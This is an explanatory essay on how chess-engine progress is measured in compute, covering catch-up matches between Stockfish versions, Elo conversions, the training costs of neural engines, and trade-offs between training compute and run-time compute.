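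Programmers measure search effort in nodes per move, the number of positions the engine examines before it plays. An engine that examines a million positions a second for four seconds searches four million nodes per move. A new version can improve by examining positions faster, scoring them more accurately or skipping more of the search tree.

Search depth alone is a poor measure of progress, because newer engine versions reach a given depth partly by examining many lines less thoroughly. Stockfish, a free engine written by volunteers, has dominated engine tournaments for years. According to the project's *Useful data* page, Stockfish 10 needs 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49 from the starting position. This is not a 338-fold speedup, since "depth 49" describes a different search in each version. A fair comparison requires the versions to play games.

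### Christiano's two matches

Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a way to do this and offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment. Take an old engine and a new one, each among the best of its time, and play two matches:

- On the old computer, slow the new engine down until the two are equally strong. The factor by which it can be slowed is the slowdown ratio.
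- On the new computer, give the old engine more time until the two are equally strong. The factor by which its time has to grow is the catch-up ratio.

The two ratios are equal only if the new engine's advantage, measured in compute, is the same at every budget. Suppose the new engine leads by 200 Elo on the old computer, and each doubling of compute adds 100 Elo to the new engine but only 75 to the old one. The new engine loses its lead after its compute is halved twice, so the slowdown ratio is 4. On a new computer 1,024 times faster (ten doublings), the new engine is 1,200 Elo above the old engine's original strength. The old engine needs 16 doublings to gain that much, six more than the new computer provides, so the catch-up ratio is 64.

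Christiano interprets the slowdown ratio as improvement on the task the old programmers wrote their engine for. The catch-up ratio also includes adaptation to bigger computers, through design choices that help only when the engine can search many positions. The same two conventions gave 340 and 3,200 for the LSTM and the transformer, depending on whether the old method's or the new method's compute budget was fixed.

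The slowdown ratio understates what programmers could have achieved on 1990s computers, because almost nobody still tunes engines for them. Practical obstacles can inflate the catch-up ratio, since most engines from before about 1996 could not use several processor cores efficiently.

Christiano later made a rough estimate from Hippke's measurements. With Stockfish 8, an entrant could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner, Fritz. Modern hardware would have reduced the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000. He gave no number for the catch-up ratio because Fritz could not in practice be scaled up to modern strength. Hardware therefore mattered more than software for reaching the standard of 1995, but less for reaching the standard of 2015. In the SAT experiment, too, software's share of the gain depended on whether the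 software or the computer changed first.

### Stockfish 8 at 1990s speeds

Before Christiano's proposal, Hippke had already tested a slowed-down modern engine in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He played Stockfish 8, released in 2016, against slower copies of itself and against older engines, and matched each speed to the computers of a given year. He estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, on a 486 processor from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips.

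The date depends on how one converts modern speeds into old ones. Hippke at first used general ratings of processor speed. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he used the number of positions per second that Stockfish 8 itself reaches on each processor:

| Processor | Year | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 |
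| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 |
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71,485,000 |

This moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC engines reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so Stockfish 8 was roughly ten years ahead of them. Hippke warns that his matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few for the older machines.

He also kept the engine's memory constant, although old computers had much less. The Stockfish project's tests suggest that this matters, but not enormously. Reducing the memory for stored positions from 256 MB to 1 MB lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 95 Elo in games with four minutes per side. A slower engine would also have fewer positions to store.

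The lead over older engines narrowed on the slowest machines. Hippke's explanation is that no algorithm can do much with so little computing time. The newer method's advantage depends on having enough compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

For the opposite test, an old engine on new hardware, Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that Stockfish won all 1,000 games. That result sets a lower limit on the gap between the engines but can't measure it. Hippke expected about one draw in 2,199 games from the published ratings, so collecting even ten draws would have taken his computer about 15 days. Giving Rebel enough extra time to make the match even could have taken far longer.

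He therefore compared two versions from a shorter span, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with a stated uncertainty of 30 to 35, which is a software gain of about five doublings. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, a hardware gain of about three doublings.

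Hippke splits the progress differently, concluding that compute explains 30 to 50 per cent of it. On eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo, which is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list, or 30 per cent of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests. But those gaps are meant to compare the versions on similar hardware, so they already measure software alone, and the gain from faster processors should be added to them. Adding 189 points for hardware to 379 for software makes software's share about two thirds, close to the five doublings out of eight.

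The figure of 32 comes from games of 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed that longer games would give a similar result. He advises playing at least 100 games per setting, but if half of 100 games are drawn, the standard error is about 25 Elo. That is equivalent to a change in compute of roughly 15 to 25 per cent, so the range of 30 to 35 looks narrow unless it combines several matches. The 32 also leaves out the compute spent on training the small neural network that Stockfish 13 uses to score positions.

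### A doubling is not worth a fixed number of points

To convert a rating gap into a compute ratio without playing such a match, one needs to know how much Elo a doubling of compute adds. Chess programmers often quote 70. The measured values vary far more than a rule of thumb can accommodate. Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, played Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013, against itself with twice the nodes, and Hippke did the same with Stockfish 8. The last column of this table applies each rate to the 379-point gap between Stockfish 3 and 13:

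| Engine | Nodes per move | Elo per doubling | Compute ratio for 379 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 2.4 |
| Houdini 3 | 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 28 |
| Stockfish 8 | 4,300 to 8,500 | 335 | 2.2 |
| Stockfish 8 | 8.7 million to 17.5 million | 14 | 140 million |

The factor of 140 million is unreliable because it rests on a gain of 14 Elo per doubling of computing time, which Hippke measured in only 100 games, too few to distinguish it from zero. His 2020 measurements, from many more games, give about 30 Elo for each of the top five doublings. At that rate, a gap of 379 Elo would still correspond to a factor of about 6,000.

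Laskos summarizes the Houdini results in a formula. If $N$ is the number of nodes per move, a doubling adds roughly

$$\frac{18{,}100}{(\ln N)^2}$$

At 17.5 million nodes, this gives 65, several times what Hippke found for Stockfish 8, so one engine's curve can't be used for another.

In the discussion of Laskos's results, the chess programmer Bob Hyatt attributes the decline to the exponential growth of the search tree. A doubling makes a bigger difference to a shallow search than to a deep one. Draws probably contribute too, because more games are drawn as both players approach faultless play, leaving the better player fewer chances to turn its advantage into points.

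Over several decades, the relationship between Elo and computing power can still look simple. Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, during which computing power grew by a factor of about $10^8$. Elo rose roughly linearly while computing power rose exponentially, and each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo, or 73 per doubling. They found similar patterns in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration.

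They also report that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in chess ratings, leaving 12 per cent for other causes such as better algorithms. It is doubtful that this split shows what caused the progress. Later programs had both faster computers and better software, so a regression on compute alone attributes much of the software's contribution to compute. Whitfill raised the same problem about the estimates for language models. Matches on equal hardware avoid this problem, and in such matches Stockfish gained hundreds of Elo points in eight years.

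### Converting a rating gap into compute

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, needed a continuous record of Stockfish's efficiency, which they used to estimate the returns to research effort. Since nobody has played catch-up matches between hundreds of versions, they converted rating gaps into compute with a single formula. For a gap of $\Delta$ Elo,

$$\text{compute ratio} = e^{\Delta/142.987}.$$

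This makes a doubling worth $142.987 \times \ln 2$, or about 99 Elo, at every level of play. With the two published gaps between Stockfish 3 and 13, the formula can be tested against Hippke's match:

| Method | Elo gap | Compute ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, independent rating list | 379 | 14 | 33% |
| Direct match at blitz speed | Not needed | 32 | 43% |
| Formula, Stockfish's own tests | 631 | 83 | 55% |

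(The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio, divided by eight years.) The conversion gives less than half the correct value with one set of ratings and more than twice the correct value with the other.

The constant comes from a small experiment by the Stockfish project, which sped the engine up by between 2 and 16 per cent and measured the gain against an unmodified copy. In games with 60 seconds per side, each 1 per cent of extra speed added 1.43 Elo, giving a constant of 143. The largest speedup tested was about a fifth of a doubling, but Stockfish 3 needed five doublings to catch up. The project recommends its linear estimate only for speedups below about 5 per cent.

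In games with 10 seconds per side, 1 per cent of extra speed added 2.10 Elo. This gives a constant of 210, or about 146 Elo per doubling of speed, and reduces the converted ratios from 14 and 83 to 6 and 20. Using 10-second games instead of 60-second games therefore changes the ratios by a factor of up to four.

The figure of 83 is probably too high because it relies on a rate from longer games. Stockfish's developers do much of their testing in very short games, where extra speed is worth more, so that rate overstates the number of doublings needed to close the gap. If Stockfish 3 needed five doublings to close a gap of 631 points, each doubling was worth about 126 points on that scale, which lies between the rates for 60-second and 10-second games.

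The 14 is too low because the formula applies a rate from self-play, 99 Elo per doubling of computing time, to a gap measured on the independent list. Self-play, in which an engine plays other versions of itself, exaggerates rating differences. Two versions of one program play alike and share most of their weaknesses, so a small improvement can decide many of their games. The same improvement matters less against unrelated engines. The list, which includes many engines, puts the gap at 379 points, while self-play puts it at 631. On the list's scale, a doubling was worth only about 76 Elo to Stockfish 3, so dividing the list's gap by 99 gives too few doublings.

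Even within self-play, the Elo gap depends on the openings used. The Stockfish project played versions 7 to 15 against one another in games with 5 seconds per side, using three collections of openings. The gap between the oldest and newest versions was 555, 628 or 661 Elo, depending on the collection. The formula converts these gaps to ratios of 48, 81 and 102 for the same two programs on the same hardware.

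The exchange rate between Elo and computing time also changed between versions. In the same tournament, 20 per cent more time added 38 Elo to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15. A fixed rate therefore understates the multiple of computing time that each Elo point represents for recent versions, relative to earlier ones.

Erdil and colleagues estimate from the formula that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year between 2013 and 2024. The 631-point gap gives the same rate, though the agreement may be partly chance because the periods differ. The direct match suggests 43 per cent a year, at least at blitz speed and up to 2021.

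### Recent versions of Stockfish

A larger catch-up experiment compares Stockfish 14, from July 2021, with Stockfish 17, from September 2024. The project played tens of thousands of games for each setting and gave the older version up to eight times as much time. It used both roughly balanced openings and openings that favour one side, and each engine played both sides in turn.

| Time per side | Lead, unbalanced openings | Lead, balanced openings | Ratio from formula | Measured ratio |
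|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s, plus 0.1 s per move | 165 Elo | 108 Elo | 3.2 or 2.1 | 6 |
| 60 s, plus 0.6 s per move | 164 Elo | 72 Elo | 3.1 or 1.6 | 16 |

The factor of 16 is a short extrapolation. In the unbalanced openings, Stockfish 14 was still 46 Elo behind with eight times as much computing time, but each doubling was adding about 40 Elo, so roughly one more would have closed the gap.

The formula is less accurate here than it was for Stockfish 3 and 13, and it gets the direction of the change wrong. In the longer games, the lead stays the same or shrinks, so the converted ratio does too, but the measured ratio nearly triples. This is because extra time helps Stockfish 14 less when it already has a lot. Doubling the time added about 60 Elo in the short games with unbalanced openings and about 40 in the long ones.

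Draws compress differences in Elo. Under the longer time control, the engines tied 62 per cent of the pairs of games from balanced openings and 15 per cent of those from unbalanced ones. The lead was 164 Elo with unbalanced openings but 72 with balanced ones, for the same engines and thinking time.

These results also cast doubt on Hippke's assumption that his ratio of 32 holds for longer games. If Stockfish 3 and 13 behave like 14 and 17, the ratio would be larger in longer games. Between versions 14 and 17, the computing time needed to play equally well halved about every 15 months in the short games and every 9.5 months in the longer ones. When the Stockfish project released version 17, it used the lower end of its evidence and told users of version 14 that they could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

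For the newest versions, only rating gains are available. The project reports that Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, and that Stockfish 19, released later that year, gained up to 44 over version 18. An outside rating list, the Computer Chess Index (2026), puts version 18 ahead of version 17 by 31, 10 and 27 points at its three time controls, from shortest to longest. The formula would convert these gains into speedups between 1.07 and 1.38. Given how far the formula underestimated the speedups for versions 14 and 17, the real speedups could be several times larger in percentage terms. Measuring them would require another match with unequal time.

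### The four questions for chess

A catch-up match compares engines at equal playing strength by giving one engine more time until both score 50 per cent. The definition of Elo then doesn't matter, because every version of the scale assigns a gap of zero. The choice of opponent can still affect the result, since an engine might match one opponent and do worse against others, so Christiano suggested checking the result against a third engine.

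The ratio measures compute as processor time per move on the same machine. Nodes are a less reliable unit for comparing engines because one engine may do much more work per position than another. Within a single version, as in Hippke's ladder for Stockfish 8, nodes and time are nearly interchangeable.

Each published ratio should also be reported with its time control. The ratio of 32 for Stockfish 3 and 13 comes from games of at most 30 seconds. For Stockfish 14 and 17, the ratio of 6 comes from 10-second games and the ratio of 16 from 60-second games. None of these matches covers the computing budget of a user who runs the engine for an hour on one position.

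An engine repeats most of its computation for every move, so a sixfold speedup applies in full to each position a user analyses. But some computation is done once and the results reused. Endgame tables, for example, list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, so an engine can look up the answer instead of searching. Christiano wanted to leave such tables out of the comparison if building them took more compute than the old programmers had available. The tables add little playing strength, and the gain has been shrinking. In the Stockfish project's tests, tables for up to six pieces added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 11 but less than 3 to Stockfish 15.

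## Neural networks inside chess engines: a training cost spread over many games

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to the engine. Volunteers train the network once, and the engine then runs it on millions of positions in every game, so Stockfish uses compute both for training and for each move.

### A network small enough for an ordinary processor

Stockfish's older scoring function added up features that experts had chosen, such as material and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. The network, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), calculates the score from where the pieces stand. A move changes only a few squares, so most terms in the network's first layer of sums stay the same, and the engine updates only the rest. This makes the network fast enough to run on a CPU during a search.

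To train Stockfish's first neural network, volunteers had the engine search millions of positions to a moderate depth, recorded its evaluations, and adjusted the network to predict them. The network therefore approximates the result of a short search in one quick calculation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network led the old scoring function by 93 Elo in 60,000 games with 10 seconds per side, and by 89 Elo in 40,000 longer games on eight processor threads. Stockfish was gaining about 80 Elo a year by the project's own count, so the first network was worth a little more than a year of ordinary progress.

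According to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the engine examined about half as many positions per second with the network as without it. A match at equal processor time already accounts for this slowdown. In games this short, measured gains from doubling an engine's time range from about 60 to 146 Elo, so a lead of 93 Elo equals making the old engine 1.6 to 3 times faster.

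Like the match between Stockfish 3 and 13, this one leaves out the compute used to label positions, train the network and try networks that failed. There seems to be no published total. It is also hard to say what a total should include, because the Stockfish 14 announcement credits part of a later improvement in the network's training to a collaboration with Leela Chess Zero, a separate project that used far more compute for training.

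### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or expert features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a large network that estimates who will win and which moves are promising, and a search that examines those moves more closely. Over nine hours, AlphaZero played 44 million games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs), while 64 newer TPUs were used to train the network to predict the results and the moves that the search had preferred.

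AlphaZero then beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second on four TPUs, and Stockfish searched 70 million on 64 CPU threads, so the hardware was not equal. The self-play games took 45,000 chip-hours. Assuming similar chips, that would be enough for 675,000 moves at the match's limit of one minute per move on four chips. A 100-game match uses only about 1 per cent of that.

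Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists AlphaZero's training compute as $1.1\times10^{20}$ operations. This figure appears to omit the self-play. At 40 milliseconds per move, 5,000 chips can play about 4 billion moves in nine hours. Each move took 800 simulations, and a network of AlphaZero's size needs about 3.5 billion operations per evaluation. Multiplying these numbers gives about $10^{22}$ operations, roughly a hundred times the listed figure.

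Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method, with volunteers supplying the computing power. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network with 243 million parameters, trained on eight graphics processors. By the usual $6ND$ rule, this training took about $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations. The training data came from 500 million games an earlier network played against itself, each with roughly 200 positions and a search of 600 nodes per move. That makes 60 trillion evaluations, or around $8\times10^{23}$ operations for a network of about 100 million parameters.

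Producing the games therefore took roughly 500 times as much arithmetic as training on them, and more than twice Epoch AI's figure for training GPT-3. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because an engine can look up positions it has already evaluated. Even so, counting only the eight graphics processors would leave out nearly all of the one-time computation.

### The amortized gain

Let $F_0$ be the old method's one-time cost and $r_0$ its cost per use, and let $F_1$ and $r_1$ be the same quantities for the new method, all in one unit of compute. After $N$ uses, the old method has cost $F_0 + N r_0$ and the new one $F_1 + N r_1$. The amortized gain is

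$$G(N) = \frac{F_0 + N r_0}{F_1 + N r_1}.$$

For very few uses, the terms with $N$ are negligible and the gain is close to $F_0/F_1$, the ratio of one-time costs. For very many uses, it approaches $r_0/r_1$, the run-time speedup. The two methods cost the same when $G(N) = 1$. Solving for $N$ gives the break-even volume:

$$N^* = \frac{F_1 - F_0}{r_0 - r_1}.$$

This applies when the new method takes more compute up front and less per use. If it takes more compute both up front and per use, its total compute stays higher however many times it is used.

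Suppose an old engine needed no training compute and uses 10 units of compute per move, while a new one took $10^9$ units to train and uses 1 unit per move to play equally well. The new engine uses less compute in total once it has played more than $10^9/9$, or about $1.1\times10^8$, moves.

| Moves | Old engine's total | New engine's total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | $10^7$ | $1.001\times10^9$ | 0.01 |
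| $10^8$ | $10^9$ | $1.1\times10^9$ | 0.9 |
| $10^9$ | $10^{10}$ | $2\times10^9$ | 5 |
| $10^{10}$ | $10^{11}$ | $1.1\times10^{10}$ | 9.1 |

A match at equal processor time would show the new engine to be ten times faster in every row. At a billion moves, the gain is only fivefold after training is counted, because half of the new engine's compute has gone into training. Whenever $F_0$ is zero, the fraction of the run-time speedup that remains equals the share of the new method's compute that goes into use rather than training.

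NNUE probably soon saved more computing time than its training used. Suppose that labelling 100 million positions took 0.1 seconds each, or 116 days in total on one processor core. If the old engine needed 1.6 seconds to match one second of the new one, users saved 0.6 seconds for every second they ran the new engine, and their savings would equal the labelling time after about 190 core-days of analysis. A thousand users running one core each would reach that total in under five hours. These labelling figures are invented, but even if the true total were a hundred times higher, users of a popular free engine would soon have saved that much time.

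In the formula, $r_0$ and $r_1$ must be the amounts of compute that two engines need to play equally well, and in chess their ratio changes with the time per move. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. The break-even volume for two engines is therefore different for blitz games and for long analysis.

### Search paid for in advance

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did almost all of the search once, before training. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess, which contain about 530 million distinct positions, and had Stockfish 16 search every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. These 15.3 billion searches would take one processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's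 estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the transformer scores every legal move and chooses the best, without looking further ahead.

| Player | Elo in the researchers' tournament | Time per position |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 0.06 s |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms for each legal move | 2,711 | 1.5 s |
| Stockfish 16, searching normally | 2,935 | 1.5 s |

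Against human players in blitz games on Lichess, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Memorizing positions could not explain this result, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. However, the system still used a little search at run time. When the network gave each of its top five moves a win probability above 99 per cent, it tended to play aimlessly instead of finishing the game, so the researchers used Stockfish to confirm the win and choose among those moves.

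Nominally, the transformer is 27 times faster than the Stockfish searches it imitates. It saves about 1.47 seconds per position, so it would have to play roughly 520 million positions to save as much time as the labelling alone took. This is almost the number of positions in the training data, because labelling each one took a search of about 1.5 seconds.

But the transformer is 412 points weaker than its teacher, so 27 is not a speedup at equal strength. The teacher also wasted time by searching hopeless moves for as long as good ones. When Stockfish searches normally for the same 1.5 seconds per position, it is 636 points stronger than the transformer. If doubling the time adds between 75 and 146 Elo, Stockfish would need only 4 to 73 milliseconds to play at the transformer's level. The transformer takes 57 milliseconds on a specialized AI chip. At equal strength, it might be slightly faster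 than Stockfish or more than ten times slower, in which case no number of games would make up for the compute used to train it. Ruoss and colleagues accept that their models are too slow for practical use. They wanted to find out whether a network could approximate a complex search, and concluded that it can do this well but not perfectly.

Monroe and Chalmers greatly reduced the computation needed to play without search. Their 243-million-parameter network scored 2,347 on the same scale, using 12.8 billion operations per move where the 270-million-parameter transformer uses 427 billion. A factor of about 20 in this 33-fold reduction comes from ranking all the moves in one evaluation instead of evaluating each move separately. The rest comes from an evaluation that takes less computation, with a design that suits the way chess pieces move.

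The comparison reverses for one-time compute. By the $6ND$ rule, training Ruoss and colleagues' largest model took about $5\times10^{21}$ operations, so the self-play games behind Monroe and Chalmers' network took around 150 times as much compute. But the Leela project had already generated those games for its own purposes, so counting all of their compute toward this one network would overstate its share.

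Savings also depend on how well the network handles the positions people give it. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses Stockfish 17 to teach another model that plays without search, and tests it on positions unlike those in its training data. If the network misjudges a position and the user has to search it anyway, that position saves nothing and shouldn't count towards $N$.

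### Development compute

Setting $F_0 = 0$ for an older engine or solver is a simplification, because even the Stockfish of 2016 used automatically tuned weights, a prepared set of openings and precalculated endgame tables. Development compute is the computation used to create and test a method, including failed attempts.

Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. If the games lasted 60 moves per side, the two test matches that measured NNUE's strength took up to 260 core-days, mostly for the games on eight threads. This could easily have been more computation than was used to label the first training positions. The project also tests many changes that it never adopts.

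Endgame tables now save very little computing time per move. They add under 3 Elo to Stockfish 15, which is equivalent to about 2 per cent more computing time. On playing strength alone, users would have to run the engine for about 50 times as long as the tables took to build before the time saved equalled the build time.

Developers of SAT and integer-programming solvers spend compute on tuning parameters against benchmark collections, and a speedup measured on those collections includes the gains from tuning without counting the compute used. Since 2025, AI agents have increased the compute spent this way and made it easier to see. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, the agents rewrote the code, checked its answers and timed it on 400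 problems. Their best solver solved 347 of the 2025 competition's problems, which the agents had not seen, while that year's winner solved 334.

With a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, the timing runs took up to 39,000 processor-hours, not counting the language models' computation. This total includes 24 solver variants that crashed, gave invalid results or ran much more slowly. If the new solver saves an average of 100 seconds per problem, users recover 39,000 hours after 1.4 million problems. Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as designed by humans, which leaves out computation used to develop the top one, which the new solver beat. According to Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, a language model produced that solver too, by improving existing code.

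Green and colleagues had an agent write a new solver from scratch for each of 189 families of SAT problems, such as formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard. The agent saw 80 per cent of a family's problems, and the researchers tested its solver on the rest. Many of the solvers recognize the original puzzle behind the formula and solve that instead. They compared each with the best of four recent competition winners for that family:

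| Effort per family | Cost | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| First version from one run | \$11 | 1.7 |
| One full run, about 1.5 hours | \$37 | 4.4 |
| Best of three full runs | About \$111 | 12, or 5 with checking |

The improvement is a ratio of penalized average times, in which an unsolved problem counts as 20 minutes. The average of \$37 per solver corresponds to the 4.4-fold improvement, since the higher figures depend on choosing from three runs. If an independent program verifies each answer, nobody has to trust the agent's solver. But for one family of problems, including the time to check the proofs turned a 917-fold improvement into a 3.6-fold slowdown.

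Green and colleagues looked for the break-even volume by simulating a user with a given number of problems and processor cores. The user could run an existing solver at once, race several against each other, or first spend time creating a specialist solver. Above 2,000 problems, creating a specialist was the best choice for most families on every size of machine. At that volume, a \$37 solver costs about 2 cents per problem. The problems must all come from one family, because most specialists reject problems from any other.

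The language model accounted for 91 per cent of the money spent but only 27 per cent of the time, so the break-even volume for the same solver depends on whether a company is short of money or time. General-purpose solvers can also benefit. Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred early specialists into a solver that won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, although the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists a different program as winner of the main track.

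Compute-equivalent gains for language models also leave out the compute used to develop new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated this compute for 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the innovations that took significant resources, development compute doubled each year. A method that halves training compute saves nothing overall until the training runs that use it have saved more compute than its development required.

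### Neural engines on old computers

A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* objected that Christiano's proposed matches could not handle neural networks. Nobody could have trained a modern network on the computers of twenty years earlier, but once trained, it would nearly always beat the old engines, even on modest hardware. The commenter concluded that most of the improvement came from hardware that made training practical, since the search methods were comparatively old.

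At one operation per clock cycle, a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common processor in 1997, would need roughly a million years to perform the $10^{22}$ operations used to train AlphaZero. Running a trained network takes far less compute. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke estimated that Leela would play at about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium under tournament conditions, although Stockfish 8 needed about half as much compute to reach that level. Larger networks might not fit in an old computer's memory.

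Christiano had already asked entrants to exclude expensively trained scoring functions and endgame tables, because he thought including them could greatly overstate the returns to human research. He had in mind a version of Stockfish from before NNUE. In reply to the objection, he said he wanted to know how much AI improves as research effort grows. He argued that if doubling research effort doubled performance in several unrelated fields, that would be some evidence about neural networks too, and he had seen no evidence that the fields were unconnected.

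This reply justifies studying older engines, but a neural engine's advantage on a 1997 computer doesn't measure better programming alone, because it also reflects training compute that nobody had in 1997. The same problem affects Erdil and colleagues' Stockfish-based estimate of returns to research. Their data run from 2013 to 2024, which includes the arrival of NNUE, so part of the gain they relate to research effort came from training compute.

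### When a one-time cost can be ignored

Someone choosing between two engines to download can ignore the compute used to train them, because others have already done the training. Run-time speedups are the relevant measure for this user, and the Stockfish project's sixfold figure for version 17 is fair for that purpose.

Developers deciding whether to train a network have to count the training compute, unless they expect to use the network so many times that this compute becomes negligible. If the old method has no one-time compute ($F_0 = 0$), leaving out the new method's one-time compute, $F_1$, overstates the gain by a factor of $1 + F_1/(N r_1)$. To keep the error to 10 per cent or less, the compute spent on using the new method, $N r_1$, must be at least ten times $F_1$. $N$ should count only the uses before a better version replaces this one, which may happen after a year or two for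 a chess network.

Including the same amount of training compute for both engines brings the ratio of their totals closer to 1. If each engine took $10^9$ units to train, and the first needs 10 units per move while the second needs 1, the second is the better choice from the first move. But after $10^8$ moves the totals are $2\times10^9$ and $1.1\times10^9$, so the overall gain is 1.8 rather than 10.

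Some one-time computation serves many products. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Green and colleagues' agents, took an enormous amount of compute to train, but its developer would have trained it even if nobody wanted a SAT solver. The \$37 covers using the model to build the solver, at the developer's prices, and is the relevant cost for someone deciding whether to order one. An estimate of how much computation society used to make SAT solving faster would also have to include a share of the model's training, and no measurement determines how large that share should be.

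## Exchanging training compute for run-time compute

Ruoss and colleagues' transformer replaced most of Stockfish's search with training, but it played worse than Stockfish, so the result doesn't give a rate of exchange between training compute and run-time compute. Finding a rate requires varying both and looking for combinations that perform equally well. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

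### Training against search in Hex

Jones chose Hex because he could change the problem size without changing the rules. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing 1,024 games between each pair. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo. Each step up in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by 7, or roughly 100,000-fold from the smallest board to the largest.

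In training and in these games, every network searched 64 positions per move. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search at playing time from 1 position to 512. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could use about 15 times less compute per move and keep the same Elo. If $C$ is the training compute and $T$ the compute per move, then at equal strength

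$$T \propto C^{-1.18}.$$

More training can replace search only until the search is down to a single position. The trade is also limited in the other direction, because each network's strength levelled off as its search grew. At a rate of 15 times less search for every tenfold increase in training compute, reducing one network's search from 512 positions to 1 is equivalent to cutting its training compute about 200-fold. Jones measured this rate only on the 9×9 board, so nobody knows whether it changes with problem size.

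The rate relates two ratios, so it doesn't mean that one operation in training replaces 1.5 operations in play. Suppose more training takes a network from $10^{16}$ operations to $10^{17}$, and the compute per move falls from $1.5\times10^9$ to $10^8$. The extra training uses $9\times10^{16}$ operations and saves $1.4\times10^9$ per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 64 million moves. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at run time than in training. He explains the surprisingly even trade by noting that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position.

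### Rates for language models

Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed five techniques for trading between training and run-time compute for Epoch AI in 2023: changing the size of the model, tree search, pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little), drawing many answers and choosing one, and chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. Their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* later quoted, was that each technique reduces one kind of compute by about a factor of ten and usually increases the other by somewhat more than that. The individual trades varied more than the rule suggests, and the survey predates reasoning models.

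Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning to pay for. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. To score 70 per cent, models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about $10^{24}$ needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his token counts give a factor of 14, or just under 1.2 orders. Run-time compute, measured in operations, may rise by less than the token count. If the model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, each of its tokens takes about a third of the operations, and run-time compute rises only about 4.5-fold.

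| Trade at equal performance | Training compute falls by | Run-time compute rises by |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 board | 10 | 15 |
| AlphaCode, more candidate programs | 10 | About 30 |
| Chinchilla in place of a smaller model trained for longer | 100 | 10 |
| Tasks with cheap automatic checking | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reasoning models, GPQA Diamond | 10 | 14 in tokens, perhaps 4.5 in operations |

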